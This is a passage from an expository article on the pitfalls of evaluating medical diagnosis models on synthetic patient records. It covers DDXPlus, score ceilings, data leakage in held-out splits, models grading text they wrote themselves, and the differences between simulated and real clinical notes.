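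The results on DDXPlus fit the arithmetic. Fansi Tchango and colleagues adapted AARLC, an earlier system that questions a simulated patient and then makes a diagnosis. The version trained to name the patient's one disease ranked it first for 99.21% of test patients. On average, it collected fewer than seven answers per patient, including the opening complaint, and uncovered only about a third of the patient's findings.

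### Whose list of diagnoses

Each DDXPlus record has two reference answers, the disease the generator drew for the patient and a list of possible diagnoses produced by Dialogue's program. The team gave the program all the patient's findings at once and answered "no" to any further question. The program considers all 440 diseases in the knowledge base, so its lists often included some outside the 49 in DDXPlus. The team deleted these, which averaged 1.78 per patient and carried about 10% of the total probability, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. For about 1% of patients, a deleted disease had been at the top of the list.

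The F1 score of 98.01% that Kang and colleagues report for these lists therefore measures how closely their model agrees with the edited output of another program. A model loses precision when it lists a disease that the program left out, even if a careful doctor would consider it, and loses recall when it omits a disease that the program listed, even if that disease makes no sense.

Agreement with this program still has some value, because doctors vetted it and Dialogue used it in a commercial service. Dialogue also tested it on real patients in an acute primary care setting, comparing its lists with those of clinicians who had not seen the evidence it collected. Fansi Tchango and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed, so a reader can't tell how much the 98% would drop if doctors wrote the lists.

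The two reference answers also imply different levels of uncertainty in the cases. The program ranked the generator's disease first for more than 70% of patients and another disease first for the rest. For the 79-year-old woman with the collapsed lung, it ranked unstable angina first and her actual disease last. Yet AARLC, using fewer answers, named the generator's disease almost every time.

The likely explanation is that AARLC learned the generator's probabilities from a million of its patients, whereas the program uses rules made for real patients. The program's makers built it for acute care, where a doctor wants to consider the most dangerous conditions early, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues say that the dataset leans towards diseases with high mortality. For a 79-year-old with chest pain, ranking heart conditions first is good medical practice, even if the simulated patient turns out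 to have something else.

### Records that start from the diagnosis

When a language model writes the records, there is no table of probabilities. In the usual method, label-first generation, the developer picks a diagnosis, puts it in the prompt, and asks for a note or dialogue about a patient who has it. Li, Wang and Yu, whom Rao and colleagues cite, call this "label-to-data". In the opposite method, "data-to-label", a model assigns a label to existing text.

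Label-first generation starts with the diagnosis, whereas in a clinic the diagnosis comes last and may never become certain. A language model asked to write about a patient with depression will tend to produce the textbook symptoms, because those are most strongly associated with the word in its training text. It is less likely to add the patient's bad knee, an answer that points to thyroid disease, or a long story about a quarrel at work. The prompt also doesn't require that another reader be able to reach the diagnosis from the text, or that the diagnosis fit the text better than the alternatives.

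Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models (Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2) on psychiatric dialogues and used a fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, to combine the three answers into a final diagnosis. Some dialogues in their paper, *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, contain little except the defining symptoms of a disorder. In one three-line dialogue, the patient reports flashbacks from an accident, the doctor asks whether the patient avoids reminders of it, and the patient says yes, driving and loud noises. The reference diagnosis is post-traumatic stress disorder. In another, the patient has felt down for weeks and enjoys nothing, the doctor asks about sleep and appetite, and the patient has lost both. The reference diagnosis is major depressive disorder.

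These dialogues are easy to diagnose because nearly every phrase the patient uses is a diagnostic criterion for the disorder. The doctor's questions also reveal the diagnosis, since a doctor who asks about avoiding reminders already suspects post-traumatic stress. The published examples cover six disorders, and the models identified all six correctly before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly changed the form of the answer, from a discussion of symptoms to a name and a code. Mistral's original answer to the flashback dialogue included a warning that a definitive diagnosis needs a full evaluation by a professional, while the fine-tuned version gave only the diagnosis.

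The reference diagnoses also go beyond what the dialogues can support. The criterion that Llama-3 quoted in its original answer requires at least five symptoms within the same two weeks for major depression. The patient in the dialogue mentions four: low mood, loss of enjoyment, poor sleep and loss of appetite. The reference code, 296.21, also specifies a single, mild episode, but the doctor never asks about earlier episodes or how badly the symptoms affect the patient's life. A model that returns this code has learned which code goes with such a dialogue, whereas a psychiatrist given the same three lines would need to ask more questions before making that diagnosis.

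The dialogues that Bandara and colleagues used may be synthetic, real but heavily shortened, or a mixture. They trained and tested on about 2,000 records, which they say they compiled from multiple sources, without naming any. They sometimes describe the conversations as ones that "simulate or replicate" psychiatric interviews, and sometimes as transcripts with diagnoses by licensed psychiatrists. They do not say that a language model wrote them.

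The paper's evidence for the system's accuracy is also thin, consisting of curves that show the penalty falling during training and a few example outputs. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of the records for testing but report no accuracy or F1 score on them. They also report no test on patients and leave clinical validation to future work. One of the published examples went partly wrong. When the three fine-tuned models read the flashback dialogue, Qwen2 answered "Unknown", and gpt-oss had to rely on the other two.

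### The ceiling

Any test has a best possible score, which depends on how often identical records come from patients with different diseases. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a study about diagnosing a disease of sheep, gives the standard formula. For a set of findings x, the best guess is the disease d with the highest probability P(d | x), and this guess is wrong with probability 1 − max P(d | x). The lowest error that any classifier can reach is the average of this quantity over all patients:

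minimum error = Σ P(x) × (1 − max P(d | x))

Naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies likelihood ratios as in the table above, reaches this minimum when the findings are independent given the disease.

On a synthetic test, the generator determines every P in the formula. The best possible score therefore depends on how ambiguous the generator's patients are, and real patients may be more or less ambiguous. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of patients with influenza and with a cold, and gives a sudden high fever to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model that diagnoses influenza if the patient has the fever, and a cold otherwise, is right 90% of the time, and no model could do better from that finding alone. Now suppose that a real clinic also sees equal numbers of the two groups, but 60% of the influenza patients and 30% of those with a cold have the fever. The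 same rule is right 65% of the time, which is again the best possible result from the fever alone. The model learned everything it could from the generator, but its score of 90% doesn't predict its 65% accuracy in the clinic. The same argument applies to F1, although the rule with the highest F1 score may differ from the rule with the highest accuracy.

Simulated patients can also be harder to diagnose than real ones, which lowers the highest score a model can reach. DDXPlus records contain what a patient can report, but no chest X-rays or electrocardiograms. A doctor who suspected a collapsed lung in the 79-year-old woman would order an X-ray and usually have the answer within the hour.

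Developers can estimate the ceiling but rarely do. *CLIMB*, a benchmark that draws some of its cases from DDXPlus, includes such an estimate. Its developers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that can't read language, on 79,877 generated cases in which each finding was marked as present or absent. They compared it with six language models that received the full record but had not been trained on the generator's cases. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the diseases the patient had, and the models were not told how many there were.

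| Diseases per patient | Logistic regression | Best of six language models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 76.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 23.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The first row shows that DDXPlus patients with one disease are almost unambiguous for a model that has learned how the generator works, so even a logistic regression can score above 0.95 F1 on them. GPT-5.6 did so badly partly because a language model that named the right disease plus one wrong one received no credit, but the gap is too wide for this to be the whole explanation.

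Other tests of general models on DDXPlus gave similar results. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, gave 730 of its cases to 22 models that had not been trained on the dataset, and let each model name five diseases per patient. The patient's disease was among the five in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, whereas AARLC reached 99% with one guess. Results also depend heavily on the test's set-up. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports accuracies between 81% and 95% for general models in one test on DDXPlus, but only 66.8% for GPT-4o in an end-to-end test that also scored which examinations it recommended.

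Fine-tuning may teach a model some ordinary skills, such as reading the record format and keeping to the list of 49 diseases. Much of the rest of what the model learns is the generator's probabilities. These are useful in a clinic only to the extent that they are accurate, and several in DDXPlus are deliberately inaccurate, including the frequency of every disease affected by the 10% floor.

Scores would be easier to interpret if developers reported the ceiling beside them. A score of 0.97 is close to perfect on a test with a ceiling of 0.975, but it leaves most of the avoidable errors in place on a test with a ceiling of 0.995. The owner of a rule-based generator can in principle calculate the ceiling from its probability tables. Those probabilities aren't available for text from a language model, so developers can only estimate the ceiling by training strong classifiers on more data until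 the score stops rising. The CLIMB team did this for patients with four diseases. Logistic regression reached 69% with 5,000 training cases, 78% with 20,000 and 79% with 80,000.

### Generators built to be hard

This is arguably a problem with easy generators rather than with synthetic tests in general, because developers can build harder ones. The table from CLIMB supports this. To make a patient with several diseases, its generator takes one DDXPlus record for each disease, all from patients of the same sex and similar age, and merges their findings. Where two records give different pain scores, it keeps the higher one. It then adds one or two unrelated complaints, at rates taken from a survey of symptoms in the general population. Findings of one disease then hide or imitate findings of another, and the logistic regression's score falls from 99.5% to 79%. When the six language models had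 to question a simulated patient instead of reading the record, none found the exact set of diseases in more than 10% of cases.

Developers can also make the patients worse at describing their symptoms. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adapted an existing patient simulator, PatientSim, by instructing it to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it has lasted, and what makes it better or worse. Some of its articulate patients offer their own diagnosis instead of details, and some talkative ones hide the gaps with irrelevant remarks. Clinicians judged these patients more realistic than the originals. Other developers simulate longer, messier material, such as the records in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which build up over many visits.

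Text from language models can be hard to classify even when nobody has tried to make it hard. In one case study by Apartsin and Aperstein, BioClinicalBERT, which had already trained on hospital notes, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.38 when routing ambulance reports that GPT-4.1-mini had written.

Generators that produce hard cases answer part of the objection to synthetic tests. When every model scores 0.98 on an easy test, a harder one can distinguish good models from mediocre ones and expose specific weaknesses. In CLIMB's controlled experiments with two diseases per patient, GPT-5.6 identified the disease behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other one, and asking further questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Such failures are informative even though the patients are invented, because a model that overlooks a second disease in a tidy simulated record gives us no reason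 to expect it to do better with a messy real one.

A high score on a hard synthetic test is more difficult to interpret because the developers still choose how hard the test is. CLIMB required estimates of which diseases tend to occur together, and DDXPlus couldn't supply them because each of its patients has only one disease. The team therefore asked a language model to estimate how much more often than chance each pair of diseases coincides. The team also rejected any patient in whom one of the diseases had no finding of its own. This rule is sensible for a benchmark because it keeps the diseases recoverable from the record, but in some real patients a second disease causes no symptom that the first wouldn't also explain. The ceiling of 79% would probably be lower without the rule, and it would be higher if fewer diseases shared symptoms.

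## What a held-out split does and does not show

Developers usually defend a score on a simulated test, whether the test is easy or hard, by pointing out that they held the test records back from training. Holding them back supports a precise statistical claim, but only about further records from the same source.

### The guarantee of a random split

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 records. The developers pick 1,000 at random, train a model on the other 9,000 and score the finished model once on the 1,000. The share of correct diagnoses is an unbiased estimate of the share the model would get right on further records from that generator. "Unbiased" means that the average score over many sets of 1,000 test records would equal the true share.

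A model's accuracy on any single test set will differ from its true accuracy by chance. For a model with true accuracy p and n independent test records, the typical difference is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.97 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points, so about 95% of test sets give a score within 1.1 points of the true accuracy. With p = 0.70 and the same n, the margin is 2.8 points. The margin for F1 has no formula this simple.

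With the 134,529 test records in DDXPlus, an accuracy of 97% has a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. Another million simulated patients would reduce that margin further, but the estimate would still apply only to DDXPlus patients.

### Held out, independent and external

A record is held out if the developers did not train on it. Two records are independent if, once you know what the source generally produces, reading one does not help you predict the other. A record is external if it comes from a source that played no part in building the model.

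Suppose a generator describes a woman with migraine and then rewords the description. If the original is in the training set and the rewording is in the test set, the rewording is held out but not independent. If the same generator describes a different woman, that description is independent but not external. A letter from a hospital that contributed nothing to the model is external, but it may not be independent if someone published it and the language model's general training data included it.

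*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, tests a retrieval program that ranks diseases by comparing a patient's findings with disease profiles in a public knowledge base. For 60.6% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases, the publication that described the patient was also a source for the profile of their disease. When the researchers removed that publication's contribution, the share of these patients whose disease ranked first fell from 49.4% to 25.6%. Some of the fall may be a loss of useful knowledge, because the removal also left less information in the profiles. Other links between the patients and the profiles remained, since one curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed about 21,800 rows to the knowledge base.

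### How test information reaches the model

*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, defines leakage as "a spurious relationship between the features and the target variable" that arises from how researchers collected, sampled, processed or modelled the data. Such a relationship raises the test score but does not hold for new patients.

Duplicate records can inflate scores on a held-out split. Suppose the same record of a man with gout appears twice in a dataset, and the developers put 15% of the records in the test set. If one copy is in the test set, the other has an 85% chance of being in the training set, where the model can memorise the answer. *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning* examines models that predict the metabolic pathways of chemical compounds and estimates that duplicates inflated published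 precision, recall and F1 scores by roughly 10%.

Near-copies can have the same effect, as Nushra, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found in a public symptom-to-disease dataset (*Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation*). Each of its 757 profiles marks which of 172 symptoms are present and names one of 85 diseases. The team deleted 32 exact duplicates and split the remaining 725 profiles at random ten times. In these splits, 91.0% of the held-out profiles differed from some training profile by at most one symptom.

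A program that looked up the most similar training profile and returned its disease was right 95.2% of the time, and the best trained classifier was right 97.5% of the time. The team then removed every training profile that had the same disease as a test profile and differed from it by at most one symptom. The lookup program fell to 86.8% and the best classifier to 94.5%, while XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, fell from 95.5% to 87.3%. The removal also left the models about 98 fewer profiles to learn from, so near-copies don't account for the whole drop. Still, a score of 95% on the original split is weak evidence of a model's ability, because a lookup can match it.

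Developers often enlarge a dataset by having a program reword each record. If every case has four versions and a random fifth of all records go into the test set, a test record has a 99% chance of having another version of the same case in the training set. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) examined 262,276 Reddit posts, 113,081 of which were altered versions of others. The posts were labeled by the forum where they appeared, not by clinical diagnosis. After a random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with a training record. Software that looks for similar wording flagged only 29.1% of the test records, and 30.0% of those it did not flag still shared an original post with a training record.

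Boulila and colleagues also cite a mental-health study in which Hammad and Rababah redid an earlier analysis that had cut up posts and multiplied some of them before separating the training and test sets. When Hammad and Rababah split the data by original post and enlarged only the training set, macro-F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67.

The same mistake occurs with tabular data. The *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* reconstructs a study that created artificial patients by blending the values of similar real ones, and only then split the data. When the data were split first, all the classifiers performed much worse, and the apparent lead of a method that compares each patient with the most similar ones disappeared.

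A held-out split can overstate a model's performance if the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. Three letters about the same simulated patient may all mention her penicillin allergy, her job as a welder and her asthma. If two of them are in the training set, the model can diagnose asthma in the third from the word "welder". The size of this effect varies. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* regrouped a public set of brain scans by patient, and accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 points. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) found that, in text, letting the same authors appear in both sets raised F1 by only about 0.7 points.

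Sadi and colleagues turned each DDXPlus finding into a fixed sentence, so the model has already read a test record's sentence about chest pain thousands of times. A model can treat such sentences as codes without understanding other descriptions of the same pain. This may be one reason their models did much worse on freshly written cases. Since every record uses the same templates, no split would reveal the problem. To detect it, developers have to write test records with different sentences.

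A letter that says "continue insulin for her type 2 diabetes" contains the diagnosis a model is meant to predict. Developers can tell the generator to leave out the name of the diagnosis. In a case study by Apartsin and Aperstein, a model wrote 1,273 messages from cancer patients without naming the emotional response each was meant to convey. Other words can still reveal the label. A simple classifier based on word counts identified those responses with a macro-F1 of 0.856, slightly higher than the 0.834 of a fine-tuned language model.

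*Data leakage detection in machine learning code* uses the term "multi-test leakage" for scoring several versions of a model on the test set and using the results to choose among them, as Ahmed did with five versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and make unrelated errors. On 1,000 test records, the best of them will score about 91.8% on average, and on 240 records about 93.6%. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which makes this inflation smaller.

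Developers can avoid most of these leaks by dividing the original cases, patients or templates between the sets before generating anything from them, and by scoring the test set only once.

### A clean split of one simulator's patients

In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) ran Synthea once, with all its disease modules, to simulate 4,884 Florida residents. They selected cases with recorded symptoms and split them by patient, with 3,163 patients for training, 904 for validation and 451 for testing, so no test patient appeared in the other sets. The test patients supplied 1,034 cases with 32 diagnoses.

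Splitting by patient keeps the model from being tested on patients in its training data, but the 1,034 cases are still not independent, because most patients contributed more than one. At an accuracy of 71%, the margin of error would be 2.8 points if all the cases were independent, and about 4.2 points if each patient's cases always succeeded or failed together.

All 451 test patients also got their illnesses from the same modules as the training patients. If the sinusitis module gave a sore throat to twice as many patients as have one in reality, it would do so in every set, and a model that had learned the wrong rate would score better than one that knew the right rate. The difference between a test score and performance in a clinic has two parts:

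score − clinical performance = (score − performance on the generator) + (performance on the generator − clinical performance)

Random selection, splitting by patient and a large test set all bring the score closer to the model's performance on new data from the same generator, but they do not affect how much the generated cases differ from those seen in the clinic.

A model can gain accuracy on this benchmark by learning how often the generator produces each diagnosis. Viral sinusitis accounts for 300 of the 1,034 cases, so a program that always answers "viral sinusitis" is right 29.0% of the time. Viral sinusitis, acute viral pharyngitis and acute bronchitis together make up 67.8% of the cases.

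Abbasian and colleagues tested five general models without training them on these records. Given about half of each patient's symptoms, none named the exact diagnosis in more than 11.0% of cases. GPT-5.5 put 80.9% of cases in the right broad category but gave the exact name in only 1.6%. Much of the low accuracy came from the missing symptoms. When a separate program asked the simulated patient follow-up questions and passed on the answers, the five models named the exact diagnosis in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases. But a model trained on the 3,163 other patients would also have learned which respiratory infection is most common in Synthea and what Synthea calls it, and both may be different in a clinic.

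### A model graded on its own writing

Dependence on the generator is greatest when the same model writes the test set and is evaluated on it. In a case study by Apartsin and Aperstein, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from women recovering from a caesarean section. Each prompt specified one of four severity levels in advance, as in other label-first generation. GPT-4o-mini then graded 750 of the messages without training on them and scored a macro-F1 of 0.980. BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers, scored 0.974 after fine-tuning on the messages. Their accuracies of 98.0% and 97.5% correspond to 15 and 19 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

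The task may be easy in part, since a haemorrhage is hard to confuse with ordinary soreness. But at least some of the distinctions are hard to learn. An older type of neural network trained on the same messages reached only 0.839, with most of its errors between the middle severity levels.

The labels may be unusually clear. A model given the severity level before it writes will tend to produce a typical message for that level, and any competent reader could then work out the level. If so, a midwife would also score about 0.98. Real messages would be harder to classify, because their writers have no severity level in mind.

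GPT-4o-mini may also score well because it makes the same mistakes when it writes the messages and when it classifies them. Suppose it wrongly classifies headache with blurred vision after a birth as routine, although the two can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. When prompted for a routine message, it might describe these symptoms, then later classify the message as routine and be scored as correct. BioBERT would learn the same mistake from the training messages, so its high score can't rule out this explanation.

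Research outside medicine shows that models score higher on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests, then gave all the tests to all seven. They measured each model's accuracy relative to the average of the seven. This relative accuracy was higher on a model's own tests than on tests written by people, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The largest cause was wrong labels, because a model often repeats the mistakes it made in the answer key when it takes the test. Familiar subject matter and writing style contributed much less.

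*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in machine translation. Each of the three models tested ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations. The bias was smaller when a separate program judged the translations. The study used mainly languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara, because all the models scored nearly perfectly on well-resourced languages, which made the bias hard to measure. The postpartum scores are also nearly perfect, so a similar bias could go undetected.

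A model that writes a test may still score poorly on it, however. In another of Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote messages to a medical practice along with their urgency labels. When it classified the messages by urgency without fine-tuning, its macro-F1 was 0.295, compared with 0.810 for a fine-tuned classifier. A model may need to be fairly capable to apply its own conventions consistently.

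Two experiments would help separate the explanations for the postpartum score. Midwives could grade a sample of the messages without seeing the intended severity, and an untrained model from another company could grade the same sample. If both agreed with the labels about 98% of the time, the labels would be clear and medically conventional. If the midwives agreed only 85% of the time, GPT-4o-mini's 0.98 would partly reflect agreement with its own mistakes.

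### Tests by another author

A cross-generator test uses different generators for the training and test records. A large drop in the score shows that the model relied on habits of the first generator. A score that holds up is weaker evidence that it did not, because language models learn from much of the same public text and may share the same textbook picture of a disease. Yuan and colleagues had several models revise one another's questions and answer keys, then combined the resulting tests. The average correlation between scores on the generated tests and scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, which is still short of full agreement.

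If developers applied the method to diagnosis by deleting every record on which the generators disagreed, they would probably remove many of the ambiguous patients, much as DDXPlus did when it discarded patients whose disease its diagnostic program had missed.

People can also write the test records, as Sadi and colleagues did with a doctor's help. Such records avoid the writing patterns of language models, but the people writing them usually start from a diagnosis too, and may describe typical patients. Human-written records are expensive, so the tests tend to be small. With 100 cases and a true accuracy of 65%, the margin of error is more than 9 points in either direction.

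In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) used different models to generate records and extract data from them. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 240 letters about patients with advanced lung cancer, and an oncologist checked each for plausibility. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted 14 items from each letter, such as mutations, treatments and survival times. Its accuracy was above 98% for most items. In batches of 40 letters it averaged 99.5%, compared with 98.0% for a person who processed one batch.

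May and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as an "upper-bound estimate" and suggest that testing on relatively clean text from other language models may explain part of the accuracy. Their stress test is consistent with this. They altered 40 letters so that each contained a typing error, a contradiction or ambiguity, and a missing fact. The typing errors made no difference, but the contradictions and especially the missing facts reduced accuracy substantially. Accuracy recovered only after a person resolved the problems that the model flagged.

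It is reasonable to expect the F1 score on synthetic letters to be an upper bound for this task, because everything the model has to find is in the letter and real letters are likely to be messier. Scores on real letters could still be higher, and the bound may not hold for diagnosis, because simulated patients can be harder to diagnose than real ones.

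## How real records differ from simulated ones

A model's score can change between simulated and real records because the two contain different combinations of text and diagnosis. If p(x, y) is the probability that a record has text x and diagnosis y, a distribution shift is a difference in p(x, y) between the training or test records and those in the clinic.

It helps to split p(x, y) into steps. The patient has a disease y, the disease produces findings f, and somebody puts the findings into words x:

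p(x, y) = p(y) × Σ p(f | y) × p(x | f)

The sum covers every set of findings that the text could describe. The formula leaves out the effect of a doctor's existing suspicions on word choice, but it separates the main kinds of shift.

If p(x | f) changes, the same findings appear in different words. A generator may write "crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm", while a nurse writes "CP rad L arm" and the patient says it feels like an elephant is sitting on his chest.

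If p(y) changes, the diseases have different frequencies. Ebola, for example, is far more common in DDXPlus than in almost any clinic.

If p(f | y) changes, so does the relation between the findings and the diagnosis. In the earlier influenza example, 90% of the generator's influenza patients and 10% of its cold patients had a sudden high fever, compared with 60% and 30% in the clinic. If both diseases are equally common, a patient with this fever has a 90% chance of having influenza in the generator's data and a 67% chance in the clinic. The relation also changes if the generator and the clinic define the disease differently.

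Finally, the generator cannot produce some records that occur in the clinic. DDXPlus contains no patient with more than one of its 49 diseases, and none with a disease outside that list.

### What reweighting can correct

A difference in disease frequencies is the easiest shift to correct. If only the frequencies differ, the model's recall for each disease stays the same, and its accuracy in the clinic is the average of those recalls, weighted by the clinic's frequencies. To correct the model's probabilities, the developer multiplies each disease's probability by its frequency in the clinic, divides by its frequency in the training data, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

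Suppose the model learned from the influenza generator and gives a feverish patient a 90% probability of influenza. In a clinic where only 5% of these patients have influenza and the rest have colds, correcting for prevalence lowers the probability to 32%. This is right if fever is as common in each disease as the generator assumed. But if 60% of the clinic's influenza patients and 30% of its cold patients have a fever, the true probability is 9.5%. The correction then removes most of the error, but the estimate is still more than three times too high.

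Reweighting can also correct for a difference in the mix of texts between synthetic and real records, provided each text implies the same diagnosis in both. The developer then has to estimate how much more or less common each kind of text is in the clinic, which is difficult when hardly any two letters are alike. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of records that the generator never wrote. If findings and diseases are related differently in the clinic, the developer needs real records with reliable diagnoses.

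### How the text differs

Synthetic notes differ from real ones even when a generator only rephrases a real note, which should be its easiest job because the note supplies all the content. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026), three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrased about 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified American hospital records. The rephrased notes were shorter than the originals, with longer sentences and fewer anatomical terms. The models sometimes misread shorthand, for example by mistaking blood pressure values for breathing rates.

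The models' versions also left out many facts from the original notes. In a sample of notes, Llama's versions kept 59% of the facts and Mistral's kept 81%. For notes longer than 2,000 words, Llama's kept 31%. The models invented facts less often than they omitted them. The originals supported 90% of the claims in Llama's versions and 97% in Mistral's.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested one set of classifiers on the original notes and another on the rephrased ones. The two sets did about equally well at predicting death in hospital, readmission and the billing group, but the F1 score for diagnosis codes was 4–10% lower with rephrased notes. Assigning these codes requires a model to find all of a patient's conditions among about 8,000 codes, so this task is affected most when a note mentions only the main problem. Rephrasing in passages of about 150 words recovered much of the loss but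 produced more unsupported claims.

Developers can add some of the untidiness of real records to simulated ones. Poulett and colleagues first replaced phrases with abbreviations from a clinician's list, but some abbreviations made sense only in certain contexts, so they had a language model insert the abbreviations instead. On clinicians' advice, they also added typing errors, with a different error rate for each simulated member of staff.

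Omissions and contradictions are harder to imitate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares clinicians' notes in two public collections with transcripts of the consultations they describe. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these may be reasonable, because a concise note can leave out part of what a patient mentioned. But a note generated directly from a diagnosis has no consultation to differ from. Apartsin and Aperstein list missing information among the features that make clinical communication hard for software, along with patients who correct themselves in mid-sentence ("two tablets, actually one").

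Real records contain a lot of copied text. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined more than 104 million notes from one American health system. They counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of all words (50.1%) were copied, and nearly half of the copied text came from another author's note. The share of words that were copied rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Copying can spread a mistake through a record or keep a symptom in today's note after it has gone. A model trained on separate simulated notes has not been trained to tell old findings from new ones.

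Whether synthetic notes are longer or shorter than real ones depends on the generator's task. Liu and colleagues' models shortened existing notes, but models that write from a brief case tend to write too much. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026) compared notes on the same two psychiatric cases by 35 psychiatrists, 24 internists and four language models. The models' notes were longer, more repetitive and more alike. Their most characteristic words included "family", "patient" and "symptoms", while the psychiatrists' included "suicidal ideation" for the depression case and "auditory hallucination" and "risperidone", an antipsychotic drug, for the schizophrenia case. Each model wrote only a few notes, so the comparison is mainly descriptive.

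Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Clinical*, found similar problems in British mental health records generated by two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. A professor of mental health nursing judged the documents broadly realistic, but some referral letters explained what an SSRI (a common type of antidepressant) is, which a colleague would already know, and some entries mentioned "antipsychotics" without naming the drug. Marijuana appeared 25 times in Llama's records of White British patients and 1,189 times in its records of Afro-Caribbean patients, although there were only twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients and their stories were otherwise identical. A model trained on these records could learn to treat ethnicity as evidence of drug use.

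Language models write notes closer to real ones when they are given real examples. Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o anonymised surgical notes on cleft lip and palate and asked for more. The generated notes scored 0.86 to 0.88 out of 1 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and their grammatical patterns were also close to those of real notes. However, notes with a high BERTScore can still differ obviously in style. In the Japanese comparison, a measure based on the number of edits distinguished the models' notes from the doctors', but BERTScore did not. The surgeon who reviewed the generated notes for Cox and colleagues found that they copied the dictation style of the surgeon who had supplied the examples. Each generated note also covered only one procedure, whereas the study's 630 real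 notes recorded 958.

### A classifier for Japanese radiology reports

The effect of these differences is clearest when researchers test one model on both real and synthetic text. In *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 3,104 Japanese radiology reports. They varied the reports by randomly combining attributes such as the radiologist's experience, writing style, body part and disease rarity. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labelled each sentence as background, a positive finding, a negative finding (such as "no sign of bleeding") or a continuation of the previous sentence. This task is simpler than diagnosis, but a diagnostic model also has to distinguish present findings from absent ones.

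In one study, researchers trained eight models on synthetic reports and tested them on 100 further synthetic reports and 280 real CT reports from seven Japanese institutions. Radiologists labelled both test sets. The synthetic reports averaged 359 characters and the real ones 224, although the real ones had slightly more sentences, so real sentences were on average little more than half as long as synthetic ones. Negative findings made up 44.0% of the synthetic sentences and 28.8% of the real ones.

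All eight models did much worse on real reports, with macro-F1 between 0.761 and 0.790, compared with 0.924 to 0.940 on the synthetic test. The model that did best on real reports, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.813 on them and 0.950 on synthetic ones.

| Type of sentence | Share, synthetic test | Share, real reports | Recall, synthetic test | Recall, real reports |
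|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 19.0% | 15.3% | 0.958 | 0.947 |
| Positive finding | 20.0% | 42.6% | 0.898 | 0.721 |
| Negative finding | 45.5% | 28.8% | 0.984 | 0.933 |
| Continuation | 15.5% | 13.4% | 0.908 | 0.692 |

The table gives two estimates of how much of the drop comes from the different mix of sentences. If Qwen3 had kept its recall from the synthetic test and only the mix had changed, its accuracy would have been 0.933, so the mix would explain 1.7 of the 13.7 points lost. Combining its recall on real reports with the synthetic mix gives an accuracy of 0.856, so the mix would explain 4.3 points. On either estimate, more than two thirds of the drop comes from the model's lower recall on real reports.

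Qwen3 probably produced false alarms at a higher rate on the real reports than on the synthetic test, although precision for positive findings barely changed, from 0.957 to 0.952. Kikuchi and colleagues take the stable precision as a sign that the models learned the essential terminology, but precision rises with prevalence, and positive findings were twice as common in the real reports. The published figures imply that Qwen3 wrongly labelled about 9 of 899 other sentences as positive findings in the synthetic test (1.0%) and 53 of 1,997 in the real reports (2.7%). If the rate had stayed at 1.0%, its precision on the real reports would have been about 0.98. The 1.0% rate is imprecise because it depends on so few sentences.

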